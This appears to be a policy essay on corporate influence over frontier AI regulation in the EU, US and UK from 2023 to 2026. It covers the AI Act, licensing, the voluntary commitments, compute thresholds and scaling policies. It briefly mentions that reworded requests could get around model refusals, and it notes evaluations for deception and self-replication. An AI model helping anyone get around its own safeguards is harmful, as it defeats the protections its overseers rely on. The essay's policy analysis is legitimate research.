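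Whether all this produced a weaker law depends on which earlier version it is compared with. The adopted Act is stricter than the Commission's 2021 draft, which did not mention general-purpose models, but weaker than the version OpenAI opposed, which would have classed all such models as high-risk. Critics of the companies tend to compare the Act with the stricter version, which lawmakers had never agreed on.

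### Why a match does not prove cause

OpenAI sent its white paper to the Commission and the Council, but the June 2023 text was the Parliament's. Members of the Parliament may have seen the paper or heard the same points from someone else, but Perrigo's account does not establish either. Microsoft and Google were making the same case, so it is also impossible to say how much difference OpenAI made.

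Lawmakers had reasons of their own for the change. The Act had regulated uses of AI from the beginning, and a rule that made a model high-risk regardless of its use would have broken with that design. ChatGPT then arrived between the white paper and the Parliament's vote and forced lawmakers to rethink the whole subject. They might well have ended up with a separate category for these models if OpenAI had never written to anyone. (OpenAI told Perrigo that it supported the separate category.)

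The exemption for assistive uses is the most suggestive of the three matches because it is specific and lawmakers added it after OpenAI had raised the problem. Daniel Leufer, an analyst at the digital rights group Access Now, said it "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI". But other employers and software companies also had obvious reasons to want the exemption. A drafting note in which an official adopted OpenAI's wording would be much better evidence of the company's influence than the match.

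OpenAI said in its defence that policymakers had asked for its views and it had given them. It also said it supported the EU's aim of making AI safe. Its main request has a serious argument behind it. The same model can write a birthday poem or screen job applicants, and its builder often does not know which use a customer has in mind. Applying all the high-risk duties to both uses would be wasteful.

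Customers often cannot fix a model's flaws themselves. A firm that rents GPT-3 to screen applicants cannot inspect its training data or retrain it, so if that data makes the model biased, only OpenAI can fix the cause. This is a good reason to place some duties on the builder, as the Act eventually did, though it does not show that the builder should carry all of them.

Leufer also accused OpenAI of inconsistency, saying that it boasted about its safety measures but refused as soon as anyone proposed making them a legal minimum. The white paper described these measures at length, including a ban on generating images of specific people, and called the company's approach "industry-leading". The criticism is somewhat unfair, because lawmakers' proposed high-risk category required much more than those measures.

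OpenAI's meeting with Commission officials on 31 March 2023 is more troubling than anything in the white paper. OpenAI demonstrated ChatGPT's safety features and correctly told the officials that instructions could make the system refuse to explain how to create dangerous substances. But researchers had already shown that cleverly worded requests could get around such refusals, so an official who saw only this demonstration would have thought the safeguards stronger than they were. Clark, by contrast, bypassed Claude's safeguards in a demonstration for the Congressional AI Caucus.

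Industry therefore probably influenced the AI Act, and in one meeting the company's advice was incomplete in a way that helped it. Whether the Act is worse for the public than the version OpenAI opposed is still disputed, and nobody has shown that OpenAI's requests caused the change. This evidence does not meet the test for capture, though drafting records could still change that conclusion.

### Licensing and the companies' accusers

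In the United States, the accusation that the companies wanted strict rules centred on licensing. Altman asked the Senate for a licensing regime in May 2023, and Senator Blumenthal later proposed a version. Congress did not enact it, for reasons that had little to do with capture, so there was no licensing policy for the companies to have captured. A failed attempt at capture would still matter, but Altman's request alone cannot establish one, because it is consistent with both honest and selfish motives.

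Some of the loudest accusers were investors and supporters of open-source AI, whose developers let anyone download and modify their models. Wei and colleagues list the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which submitted evidence to the House of Lords; Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta; and Clément Delangue, head of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. They complained that the leading laboratories would use public fear of AI to win rules that kept out everyone else.

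The economics behind the complaint are sound, because any fixed cost takes up a larger share of a small firm's budget. Suppose, hypothetically, that getting a licence costs $5 million in testing, legal work and delay. That would add 5% to the costs of a company that spends $100 million on a model, but double the costs of a start-up that spends $5 million.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) describes a further problem for open-source developers. They often cannot monitor how people use their models, and anyone with a model's weights can usually remove its safeguards with very little computing power. A licence that required monitoring or permanent safeguards would therefore ban open models, even if it did not mention them. Ball adds that a threshold drawn around today's most capable models will later cover many more, including those of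 smaller firms that may be unable to comply.

The usual answer is that licensing would apply only to the most expensive models, so it would not affect most start-ups. This works if someone keeps raising the threshold, which would be hard for a slow legislature. On open models, the answer is that a duty may be right even if some developers cannot meet it. If people could remove a model's safeguards and use it to build biological weapons, that would be a reason to have the rule. Ball thought the benefits of open frontier models probably outweighed the added risks in 2025, but he said this could change.

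Wei and colleagues questioned whether some of the accusers were sincere, because the accusation served their own interests. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI start-ups, Meta was giving its models away, and Hugging Face depends on people sharing theirs. Officials have reason to keep those interests in mind, but those interests do not rebut the accusation, because neither Altman's commercial interest nor LeCun's settles whether licensing is a good idea.

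The open-source side also lobbied for weaker rules. Interviewees told Wei and colleagues that industry had tried to get a broad exemption for open-source models into the AI Act and to raise its compute threshold, so that fewer models would count as advanced. Two interviewees independently mentioned Cédric O, a former French government minister who joined the start-up Mistral and lobbied for a provision that would have exempted it. The adopted Act contains a partial exemption for open models. If a match between a company's request and the law is proof of capture, then Mistral captured policy as well as OpenAI.

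The two camps have since moved closer together. Andreessen Horowitz, an investor that had accused the leading laboratories of wanting too much regulation, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, have both funded the same super PAC, an American campaign group that can raise unlimited money. It has pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote "industry-friendly policies", according to Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. Their shared funding is hard to reconcile with the idea that OpenAI's leaders had a lasting plan to use regulation to drive their rivals out of business.

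### Whether safety rules invite capture

A more general accusation, which does not depend on Altman's motives, is based on economists' theory of "bootleggers and Baptists". The theory is named after two groups who both gained from bans on Sunday alcohol sales. The Baptists wanted the ban on moral grounds, and the bootleggers wanted it because it closed the legal shops. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists, which makes the AI companies that would profit from strict rules the bootleggers.

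The theory helps explain why such an alliance might win, but it cannot show whether the rule is bad, because the Baptists may be right about alcohol. If licensing would prevent a disaster, it would serve the public even if OpenAI made money from it, and under Wei and colleagues' test it would not be capture.

In *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025), Thomas Metcalf argues that AI safety rules are particularly vulnerable to regulatory capture. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, he warns that powerful incumbents can exploit such rules for economic or political advantage, and describes the harms and injustices that would follow. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, cites him as saying that capture is made easier by rapid innovation, an information asymmetry between industry and regulators, and the concentration of resources in a few firms.

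All three conditions were present in 2023. They made capture a risk, but they do not show that it happened. Licensing was the rule that best fitted Metcalf's warning, and it failed. The same conditions would also help companies obtain rules that are too weak, so an official cannot use them to decide whether to favour stricter or looser rules.

Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, goes much further, arguing that legislators should mostly leave AI alone. He thinks they lack both technical expertise and an understanding of how firms use the technology in practice. When they go to the companies for help, the companies shape the rules and "convert public fears into private moats". He would rely on general law that long predates AI, such as negligence, fraud and consumer protection, because a company would find it harder to shape rules to its advantage when they apply to everyone.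 For example, American consumer law already forbids deceptive practices, so he sees no need for a special statute on websites that trick people into subscriptions.

This argument is persuasive for fake countdown timers but less so for frontier models. A court deciding whether a laboratory was negligent needs to know what careful testing looks like, and many of the people who could explain it work for laboratories. Courts, instead of legislatures, would depend on company experts, although the other side could at least cross-examine them. Courts also act mainly after someone has been harmed. Dickinson would leave accidents that are nobody's fault to private insurance, which works well for cars but would be of little use after an epidemic.

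His remedy also resembles the outcome that most of the interviewed experts feared, which was little or no AI regulation. A legislature that tries to avoid one kind of capture by not regulating AI may give companies that lobbied against regulation what they wanted.

Ball proposes a middle course, in which the government would authorise several private bodies to certify frontier developers. Developers who chose to take part would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of the models. He prefers this to one central regulator partly for political reasons. However, Wei and colleagues warn that companies can capture private auditors much as they capture public agencies. A developer that can choose among several certifiers has a reason to choose a lenient one, so Ball's plan includes safeguards against a "race to the bottom".

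### The federal law that Congress did not pass

The accusation of weak rules fits the United States better. Congress passed no general law on frontier AI in 2023. According to figures from the campaign group Public Citizen that Wei and colleagues cite, the number of lobbyists on AI issues rose by 120% that year, and industry organisations had hired 85% of them.

Companies' public statements were also an unreliable guide to what they wanted. Wei and colleagues write that many firms supported regulation of general-purpose AI in public but were much less supportive in private, and that trade associations generally lobbied against any such rules. A chief executive could therefore ask senators for regulation while an association his company helped fund argued against it. Officials tend to treat an association's view as the industry's consensus, so the private message matters at least as much as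 the public one.

Still, the absence of a law is weak evidence of capture. Congress often fails to legislate when its members disagree, and in 2023 they were still learning what a large language model was. Attributing the result to industry would require finding a bill that had enough support to pass until lobbyists intervened. It is also unclear whether the public lost out, since a law written hastily by people who did not understand the technology could have been worse than none.

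Most of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed in early 2024 did not believe industry had captured American policy on general-purpose AI, though many were uneasy about how much influence it had. The researchers warned that accusations of capture can be premature while debate continues. The interviews are now nearly three years old and cover only the United States.

### What the experts reported

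The interviews are more informative about how companies exerted influence than about what that influence achieved. Agenda-setting came up most often, in 15 of the 17 interviews. It means influencing which problems and solutions policymakers consider, before anyone drafts a rule. Advocacy, meaning direct contact such as meetings, dinners and hearings, came up in 13 interviews, companies' control over information in nine, and the social or intellectual status of company leaders in seven.

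Experts described several kinds of agenda-setting. Companies told officials that regulation would cost America its race with China, or that safety and innovation were opposites. They ran workshops on which risks mattered most and published their own safety policies, which could become the starting point for any law. One expert said that companies liked to argue over technical details, and compared this to debating a military campaign using statistics that only the army could produce, where a critic might have a good point about whether to fight at all but would lose the argument about the numbers.

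None of the experts interviewed said that officials identified with the AI industry the way bank supervisors are supposed to have identified with bankers. Kwak's theory of cultural capture might lead one to expect such identification, but the experts thought status mattered more, since some politicians wanted to be seen with "the cool tech CEO".

These counts have limits. The researchers chose interviewees partly through their own contacts, and ten of the 17 interviews were with people at think tanks, advocacy groups and foundations. Only two were with people who had worked in Congress. The interviewer showed each expert a table of possible mechanisms before asking which ones mattered, which made the listed mechanisms easier to name than others. The count of 15 out of 17 therefore shows that most of these experts considered agenda-setting important, but it does not measure how often agenda-setting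 happened or whether it worked.

The study also came out of RAND, whose chief executive had ties to Anthropic. This has no visible effect on the findings, which are unflattering to AI companies. A more important limit is that the study covers only corporate influence. Foundations such as Open Philanthropy also affected which risks Congress discussed, and the interviews cannot show which group had more influence.

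### Capture in the news

Birhane and colleagues tried to count capture directly. They listed 27 patterns, including lobbying, political donations, hiring former officials and "hyping technologies", and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles. The arguments that most often accompanied these patterns were that regulation stifles innovation, is red tape, and harms the national interest. All three are arguments for weaker rules, which is further evidence that the pressure was usually in that direction.

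The total depends heavily on which articles the researchers read. They took 25 from a private forum where researchers shared stories about AI regulation and capture, and 75 from Reuters coverage of three international AI summits and the final negotiations on the AI Act. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the forum articles but only 3% of the Reuters ones. The Reuters figure is ambiguous, because lobbying usually happens in private and a news agency reports it only when someone finds out.

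Deciding what counted was also difficult. Two people read each article separately and at first chose exactly the same patterns for only 21 of the 100. For 35, they had no pattern in common. They then discussed each disagreement until they agreed or dropped the item. This is a normal way to handle a new set of categories, but it means another team might well arrive at a number far from 249.

The larger difficulty is that finding a pattern of capture does not show that capture occurred. An executive who tells Reuters that regulation stifles innovation adds to the count even if no official listens and even if he is right. Under Wei and colleagues' test, such a remark is at most an attempt at influence. Birhane and colleagues say that their data cannot link the patterns to regulatory outcomes. They still urge policymakers to treat corporate capture as an emergency, and their summary describes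 a threat to the rule of law. Those conclusions may be correct, but they need evidence about outcomes, which a count of news articles cannot provide.

### Public comments and private briefings

In the United States, federal agencies generally have to publish a proposed rule, invite public comments and consider them before deciding. Some scholars fear "information capture", in which companies swamp an agency with so much technical material that only they can follow it. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, looked for signs of this in comments on AI. They gathered 13,698 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information, then removed duplicates and most of the very short ones. They used a language model to extract every source cited in the remaining 2,664.

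Businesses cited few sources. For a comment of typical length, the results imply about four citations from a business, nearly seven from a trade association, and between eight and ten from a university, civil society group or government body. Businesses mostly cited websites. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, and civil society groups at more than three times the rate of businesses. The researchers concluded that public comments alone gave little support for the fear of information capture.

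Part of the gap arises because a company could send a short letter and leave the legal argument to its trade association. Trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of individual firms, so treating the two as separate groups makes industry look less well prepared than it was.

Citations are also a poor measure of what companies know, because OpenAI's advantage over officials in 2023 lay in unpublished facts about its models, which nobody could cite. Tran and colleagues could have found the same pattern even if companies had a great deal of private knowledge and universities had none. Their "business" category covers firms of every kind, so it does not isolate the four frontier companies. Because many of the 40 proposals and requests never led to a rule, the researchers could not test whether the better-documented comments had more effect.

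Company staff have good reasons to behave differently in a private briefing than in a public comment. Anyone can read a public comment, including rivals, journalists and lawyers who might quote it in court years later. A briefing for a minister leaves little record. The adviser can show an unreleased model, adjust the argument to the listener and leave out whatever is inconvenient, with no academic present to object.

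Agencies ask for comments after they have decided what to ask about or drafted a proposal, but a company can brief officials earlier. A think-tank executive told Wei and colleagues that the period before a draft exists is "potentially the most important", because the first draft fixes much of what follows. The share of citations in public comments cannot measure influence over the questions.

Even when an agency responds to a comment, the comment may not have influenced the rule. Tran and colleagues cite Alexander Love's study of 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often mentioned comments from well-resourced groups only to reject them, which Love explains as a way to protect the rule from legal challenge.

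OpenAI's white paper belongs with the private briefings, because officials in Brussels had it for nine months before TIME published it. If it had been a public comment, Chander and Leufer could have responded to it in September 2022, before the Parliament had settled its text.

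## Which safety ideas reached policymakers and which did not

Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed thought that companies influenced which problems and remedies policymakers considered. One way to check this is to trace individual proposals from the people who first made them to the officials who adopted or ignored them. Several proposals that succeeded in 2023 came at least partly from independent researchers, while licensing failed even though OpenAI supported it. The adopted versions required little of the companies, which is clearer evidence of their influence.

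### Two papers with mixed authors

Two papers from mid-2023 contain early versions of most of the ideas that governments later took up. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, May 2023) proposed testing general-purpose models for nine dangerous capabilities, including cyber-attack, deception, help with weapons, and the ability to spread to other computers. It also proposed testing whether models would tend to use such capabilities harmfully. "Extreme" meant harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. Thirteen of the paper's 21 authors worked for frontier companies: ten for Google DeepMind, two for OpenAI, and Clark for Anthropic. The other eight included Christiano and Yoshua Bengio, a prominent computer scientist at the University of Montreal.

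In July, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) included such tests in a plan for regulation. The plan had three parts: a process for setting safety standards, a duty on developers to register with the government and report to it, and a way to enforce the standards. Anderljung and colleagues thought self-regulation would probably not be enough. Seven of the 24 authors listed a post at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, and an eighth did the work as an OpenAI contractor. Two more were at Akin Gump, a law firm that later lobbied for OpenAI. Of the six lead authors, three worked for companies and three for think tanks or research institutes. Seven people co-authored both papers, so the two papers did not give officials independent opinions.

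Anderljung and colleagues raised the danger of capture themselves. They wrote that an industry could capture regulators who knew much less than it did, and that regulation could strengthen the leading companies even when regulators were competent. Their remedies included bringing many interest groups into rulemaking, relying on independent experts, and making officials wait before taking jobs with companies they had regulated. (The waiting period has a cost, since an engineer may be less willing to spend two years in government if she cannot go straight back.)

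### Licensing

The idea of licensing AI is older than ChatGPT. Andrew Tutt's law review article *An FDA for Algorithms* compared it to drug approval in 2017. *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (2022), which appeared two months before ChatGPT, argued that well-funded, independent agencies should have to certify large models before anyone could sell them. In the spring of 2023, RAND's Alstott sent his plan to congressional staff, and then Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency. Matheny, RAND's chief executive, wanted the government to stop companies from freely sharing models above a certain size and capability.

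Anderljung and colleagues distinguished a licence to release a model from a licence to develop one. Drug regulation works like a release licence, since a company needs approval before selling a medicine. They thought a release licence might not be enough for very dangerous models, because someone could steal a model before its release and companies often use models internally first. American law already imposes development-stage controls on experimental aircraft and on people who hold certain dangerous pathogens.

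The 2023 paper "Frontier AI Regulation" did not call for immediate licensing. It argued that only the riskiest activities justified licensing, and that requiring it for that year's models could burden developers out of proportion to the danger. The public seems to have been less cautious about licensing. In polls the paper cites, 52% of respondents supported advance approval of certain AI systems in January 2022, and 70% did in April 2023.

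The proposal got as far as an outline for a law, which Blumenthal and the Republican senator Josh Hawley published in September 2023. The idea came from academic work, and by then it had a think tank's detailed plan and the support of the industry's best-known chief executive. Opposition from Clark and from open-source developers probably hurt its chances, but Congress might well have failed to act anyway.

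### Testing and the July commitments

*Red-teaming*, in which people try to make a system fail or misbehave, came to AI from military planning and computer security. ARC Evals tested GPT-4 for the ability to replicate itself before Shevlane and colleagues published their wider list of dangers. Clark, a co-author, was recommending tests to officials in Washington.

The voluntary commitments of July 2023 turned testing into official policy. In White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies promised to:

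1. test their models internally and with outside experts
2. share information about risks with one another and with governments
3. protect unreleased model weights from theft
4. reward outsiders who report flaws
5. help people recognise AI-generated audio and images
6. publish reports on what their models can and cannot do
7. prioritise research on social risks, including discrimination and threats to privacy
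8. build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change

The tests were to cover weapons, cyber-attacks, control of physical systems, self-replication and bias. But the commitments that mentioned particular models, including those on testing and reporting, applied only to models more powerful than any released by July 2023. The models people were already using were therefore exempt, and the text named GPT-4 and Claude 2 among them.

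The eight commitments also omit an important recommendation from Shevlane and colleagues' May paper, that a company should delay a training run or pause one already under way if test results are worrying enough. The companies promised to run tests and publish reports on them, but none of the commitments specifies what a company must do if a model does badly.

Biden's executive order in October went further by requiring developers of the largest models to give their test results to the government. Trump withdrew that requirement on his first day back in office in January 2025, calling it overly burdensome, CIO Dive reported.

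### Independent audits

*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) set out an early plan for outside checks on AI developers. It proposed private regulators that would work under government oversight, because public agencies moved too slowly and had too little money to keep up. Clark was at OpenAI at the time. Gillian Hadfield, of the University of Toronto, later co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation*. Ball's 2025 plan for private certifiers takes much the same approach.

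According to Anderljung and colleagues, a useful audit needs auditors who have experience with the newest models, enough access to test them under realistic conditions, and enough time and money. The auditors should also publish their results or send them to a regulator, and be able to quickly check any later change to the model. Without these conditions, an audit could give false reassurance. The paper cites a survey of 51 experts in which 98% agreed that leading laboratories should commission outside audits and red-teaming.

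The July commitments contain a much weaker version. Companies promised to draw on independent experts for red-teaming, but they could choose the experts and decide how much access to give them. Nobody outside the company had to approve a release. California's legislature came closer in 2024 with SB 1047, which would have required annual outside audits for developers of the largest models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

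### Compute thresholds

A government that wants to regulate only the most dangerous models has to decide which ones to look at before anyone has tested them. The amount of computation used in training is convenient for this, because a developer can estimate it in advance. A common rule of thumb multiplies the number of parameters in a model by the number of tokens (word fragments) in its training data, and then by six. A model with a trillion parameters, trained on ten trillion tokens, would take about

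6 × 10¹² × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁵ operations.

Biden's order set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵, according to Longterm Wiki. The model in the example would therefore fall under the EU's rule but not the American one.

Anderljung and colleagues had suggested a compute threshold in July 2023, but only as a first way to find models that might be dangerous. They warned that regulators would have to consider other features over time, because better data and algorithms can produce an equally capable model with less computation. Matheny had also mentioned computation when he called for licensing. This idea, too, came from both company staff and outsiders, and companies that accepted a threshold in principle still had reasons to argue about where to set it.

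The warning was sound. Longterm Wiki finds that no model crossed the American threshold before Trump revoked the order, and it estimates that GPT-5, released later in 2025, took only about 3 × 10²⁵ operations. OpenAI has not published the figure. If the estimate is roughly right, the 2023 rule, which was meant to cover future models, would not have applied to OpenAI's flagship two years later.

Sara Hooker, who co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation*, has since examined how developers could get around compute thresholds with techniques such as federated learning, which spreads training across separate sets of data. Yew and Judge (2025) cite her work in *Anti-Regulatory AI*. Mondaq's *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't* lists other possible triggers, including the cost of developing a model, its success at finding software flaws, and the number of commercial users. Each has a gap. For example,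 a cost threshold misses cheap but capable models, and nobody knows how many users a model will have until after its release.

### The companies' own safety policies

ARC Evals originated the "responsible scaling policy", a document in which a company sets out what it will do as its models become more dangerous. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023 and credited ARC Evals with the approach. Its policy defined AI Safety Levels, modelled on the levels that laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. If tests showed that a model could substantially help someone cause a catastrophe, Anthropic would pause unless it had stronger security and safeguards in place.

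The British government took up the idea within weeks. Its technology secretary asked leading companies that month to publish their safety policies, which they did on 27 October, according to the UK Government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. The government released *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) the same day. It describes nine processes, six of which came from the July commitments. Officials added monitoring for misuse and checks on training data, and listed "responsible capability scaling" first, under almost the same name that Anthropic had used a month earlier.

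In the British version, the government suggested that companies define each risk threshold precisely enough that different observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had crossed it. Companies would tell the government when a model crossed a threshold, and would prepare to pause development or release if the planned safeguards were not ready. But the government mandated none of this, and wrote that the companies would be "best placed" to decide which processes applied to them.

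This idea moved more visibly than any other from a company into an official document, although it began with a non-profit. It also spread well beyond the companies that Britain consulted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites later frameworks from Amazon, the South Korean company NAVER and G42 of Abu Dhabi.

### Labels on AI-generated content

The European Commission was thinking about labels two years before the July commitments. Its 2021 draft of the AI Act required people to disclose deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, videos or recordings. In the same year, Microsoft helped found an industry coalition to develop a technical standard for recording where a piece of media came from.

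In July 2023 the companies promised to develop watermarks or similar marks showing which service had made a piece of audio or an image. The promise did not cover text, the main output of ChatGPT and its rivals, or content that anyone could easily recognise as artificial, such as the standard voices of AI assistants. The White House's *EO 14110* then said that Biden's administration would help to develop labels and ways of tracing content.

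Some of the resistance came from outside the AI industry. Miller reported that at the Senate's seventh forum, on transparency and copyright, the Motion Picture Association argued that forcing studios to put "made with AI" notices into film scenes could violate the First Amendment. The frontier companies could promise labelling fairly easily, since a watermark does not delay a release. Labelling does little to stop a determined fraudster, who can use a system that adds no mark.

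### A pause and other limits on development

In March 2023, before either of the joint papers appeared, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. By December it had nearly 34,000 signatures, according to Miller. The leading signatories included Russell, Bengio, Elon Musk and the chief executive of Stability AI, so the idea had some support in the industry, but none of the four frontier companies backed it.

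Besides a pause, the letter called for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks, audits and certification, liability for harm, and public money for safety research. Several of these proposals became official policy within eight months, but the pause, the letter's main request, did not. An official who opposed the pause could still have taken the other ideas from its supporters rather than from a company.

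Supporters of a pause argued that developers were building systems they could not understand or reliably control, and that society needed time to catch up. Critics mainly objected that less careful developers would use the time to close the gap, and that nobody could check whether laboratories in other countries had stopped. The case for a pause depends largely on how far ahead the careful developers were and whether governments could monitor large training runs. Officials in 2023 had little independent evidence on either point.

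Senators did hear from supporters of a pause. Russell and Bengio spoke at the Senate's eighth forum in December, on catastrophic risk, alongside Malo Bourgon, head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that has long warned about advanced AI. Schumer set aside the first hour for long-term risks and the second for solutions (*Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, 2023). Bourgon told Miller that the odds of disaster were unacceptably high, whatever the exact figure. Russell complained that none of the guests who saw no risk claimed to know how to control advanced AI systems. Several guests told Miller that participants quickly dismissed the theory that companies were raising alarms to capture regulation.

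Company employees co-wrote papers that suggested weaker limits on development. Shevlane and colleagues wrote that a mature system of regulation might require approval from an outside auditor or regulator for a risky training run. Anderljung and colleagues suggested avoiding large jumps in capability between generations of models. The July commitments included neither suggestion. The British paper kept only the idea that a company should prepare to pause if its own safeguards were not ready. This leaves the decision with the company and lets everyone else continue.

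### Strict liability and public computing

Under *strict liability*, a developer must pay for the harm its model causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. Under the more common rule of negligence, the victim must show that the developer was careless. Gabriel Weil, a legal scholar, calls liability the "indispensable core" of AI governance in a 2025 paper that *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites.

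Strict liability suited officials who lacked expertise. To write a good testing rule, they needed to know what careful testing looks like. Strict liability leaves that problem to the developer, who knows more and has a financial reason to use that knowledge. It works less well for very large disasters. If a model does $500 billion of damage and its developer is worth $50 billion, the developer can pay at most a tenth of the bill, so it faces much less of the risk than the theory requires. Insurance would help only if insurers offered enough coverage.

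Strict liability is absent from the July commitments and the British paper on safety processes. This is weak evidence that companies blocked it, because the commitments were voluntary and a company is unlikely to volunteer to pay for accidents it could not have prevented. In 2022, the European Commission had proposed a separate AI liability law that would have made fault easier to prove but still required proof of it. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

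The proposal for public computing power for researchers got further. Academics at Stanford had called for a national research cloud in 2020, and a federal task force published a plan for one in January 2023. Anderljung and colleagues also wanted governments to offer computing resources to academics. Biden's order led to a pilot programme in January 2024. The pilot relied partly on contributions from technology companies, so it was not the fully public alternative some supporters wanted.

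### Discrimination and jobs

Campaigners against biased algorithms reached the White House before most of the people who worried about extreme risks. The White House published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT came out. Concern about extreme risks did not displace present harms in American policy in 2023. The July commitments asked companies to test for bias and report on fairness, and Biden's order had sections on civil rights and workers.

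The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) said that existing international and domestic processes were the best place to deal with risks outside the summit's scope. This division of labour is sensible if those processes are strong, but Britain's domestic plan asked existing regulators to follow principles and created no new law.

The companies gave less attention to job loss than to bias. The July commitments mention workers only once, in a promise to support training so that they could "prosper from the benefits of AI". Unions had more success outside government. After a strike in 2023, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA won a contract with the film studios that gave its members substantial control over digital copies of themselves, according to Miller. Most other people with something to fear from AI could not usefully strike.

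People concerned with present harms and people concerned with extreme risks disagreed partly about evidence. Algorithmic discrimination had documented victims, whereas the extreme harms were forecasts. Shevlane and colleagues anticipated this objection by citing a 2022 survey of AI researchers, in which 36% thought that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as a nuclear war this century. That result is a strong reason to investigate, but officials can't use it to work out which rule would help.

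They also disagreed about whether the two subjects competed. Anderljung and colleagues wrote that governments should urgently address the risks of current systems, and that rules for frontier AI would add to this work. Okezue Bell, who ran the technology non-profit Fidutam, told Miller that several guests at the eighth forum thought dealing with near-term problems would help to prevent long-term ones. Some remedies do help with both, since outside testing can reveal racial bias as well as knowledge of pathogens. But a company can train a tool for sorting job applications with a tiny fraction of the computation needed to reach any threshold, so rules that apply only to frontier models will not cover it. Money and legislative time are also limited, so work on one kind of rule leaves less for the other.

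The AI Now Institute has set out a rival agenda. Tech Policy Press' *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* lists its main points: bans on the worst uses of AI, proof before release that systems work, limits on how companies collect and reuse data, and stronger antitrust enforcement. Testing before release overlaps with what the frontier companies were offering, but the other measures would burden them much more.

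### Did the companies filter the ideas?

Company support does not fully explain which ideas succeeded with officials. Licensing failed even though OpenAI supported it, while protection from discrimination entered the executive order largely because of civil rights groups and officials who had worked on it for years. Safety policies and tests for self-replication came from ARC Evals, though it needed the companies' cooperation to try them out.

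British officials also consulted widely. The expert reviewers of the UK Government's *Capabilities and risks from frontier AI* (2023) included Bengio and Christiano, who worried about extreme risks, and Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI. GO-Science, the government's science office, thanked more than 50 experts for help with another paper on future risks. Ministers later reported in the UK Government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* that all four frontier companies supported their approach, as did many academics and civil society groups. This claim deserves some caution because the government was describing support for its own policy, but it does not suggest that officials heard only from companies.

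How the ideas changed before they became official makes a better case for filtering. The commitments dropped the duty to act on bad test results and replaced independent audits with experts chosen by the company. In Britain, safety policies came with a government statement that nobody had to follow them. An idea had a much better chance of becoming official in 2023 if companies could carry it out on their own terms.

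Company pressure is only one explanation for why voluntary measures came first. The White House could not create a licensing agency or a liability rule without Congress, and Sunak's government had already decided not to rush into legislation. Officials who wanted something within weeks had to ask companies for promises, and companies agree only to promises they find acceptable. Voluntary measures would probably have come first even without lobbying.

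More direct evidence of filtering comes from 2026. Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model, had persuaded Trump's White House to consider government checks on new models, according to CIO Dive. In mid-May the White House was about to issue an executive order letting the government review frontier models for up to 90 days, with some compulsory elements. It dropped the order at the last minute as technology leaders phoned to lobby against it, CPO Magazine reported. The order Trump signed in June was voluntary and allowed up to 30 days. Some of his own advisers had also thought 90 days too long, so the lobbying may not fully explain the change. Still, the versions from before and after the calls can be compared, which is not possible for the commitments of 2023.

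### Safety as an argument for voluntary standards

Yew and Judge think safety research can help companies avoid regulation. They build on work by the legal scholar Tim Wu, who described in 2003 how the designers of file-sharing networks used software to reduce the burden of copyright law. They distinguish technologies that help a company get around existing rules from those that influence future rules, and they put evaluations, open models and techniques for aligning AI with human intentions in the second group.

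They argue that companies present their tests as rigorous enough to show when a model has become dangerous, which supports leaving decisions to the companies, but also describe the science of testing as "nascent", which supports delaying any law. OpenAI used the word in a 2023 response to the American government, and Anthropic's Amodei used it in 2024 when he argued against legislating too prescriptively on SB 1047. They add that governments and universities then work on improving the tests, partly with company money, and that their involvement makes the voluntary system look more trustworthy.

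The two claims are compatible, because a test can be good enough to catch some dangers and still too crude to write into a statute. The serious question is what should apply until the tests improve. Companies proposed promises, but a legislature could choose strict liability or a general duty of care, neither of which depends on a mature science of testing. Yew and Judge argue persuasively that talk about the state of the science drew attention away from such alternatives.

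*Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) gives a different reason for doubt, arguing that regulators wrongly treat AI tests like crash tests for cars, because a score on a safety test does not show how the model will behave after release. If that is right, laws and company promises based on these scores would give false assurance.

Yew and Judge accept that governments need technical experts to check what companies say, and they do not claim that the technologies fail to protect anyone. Anderljung and colleagues give the best available reply to the rest of the critique. They wrote that self-regulation would not be enough, and they saw voluntary standards as a first step that would give regulators something concrete to enforce, as product standards have long done in the EU. The companies likewise stated in the July commitments that they intended to keep them only until regulation on the same issues came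 into force.

This reply depends on companies accepting the law when it arrives. The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* points out that large parts of the technology industry fought SB 1047, a bill requiring fairly basic documentation and review from the largest developers. OpenAI opposed the bill, but Anthropic concluded that the benefits of an amended version probably outweighed its drawbacks. Practices that began as promises did become law in Brussels and, a year later, in California.

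### The law in 2026

The table covers the EU and the United States, since Britain has no general law on frontier AI.

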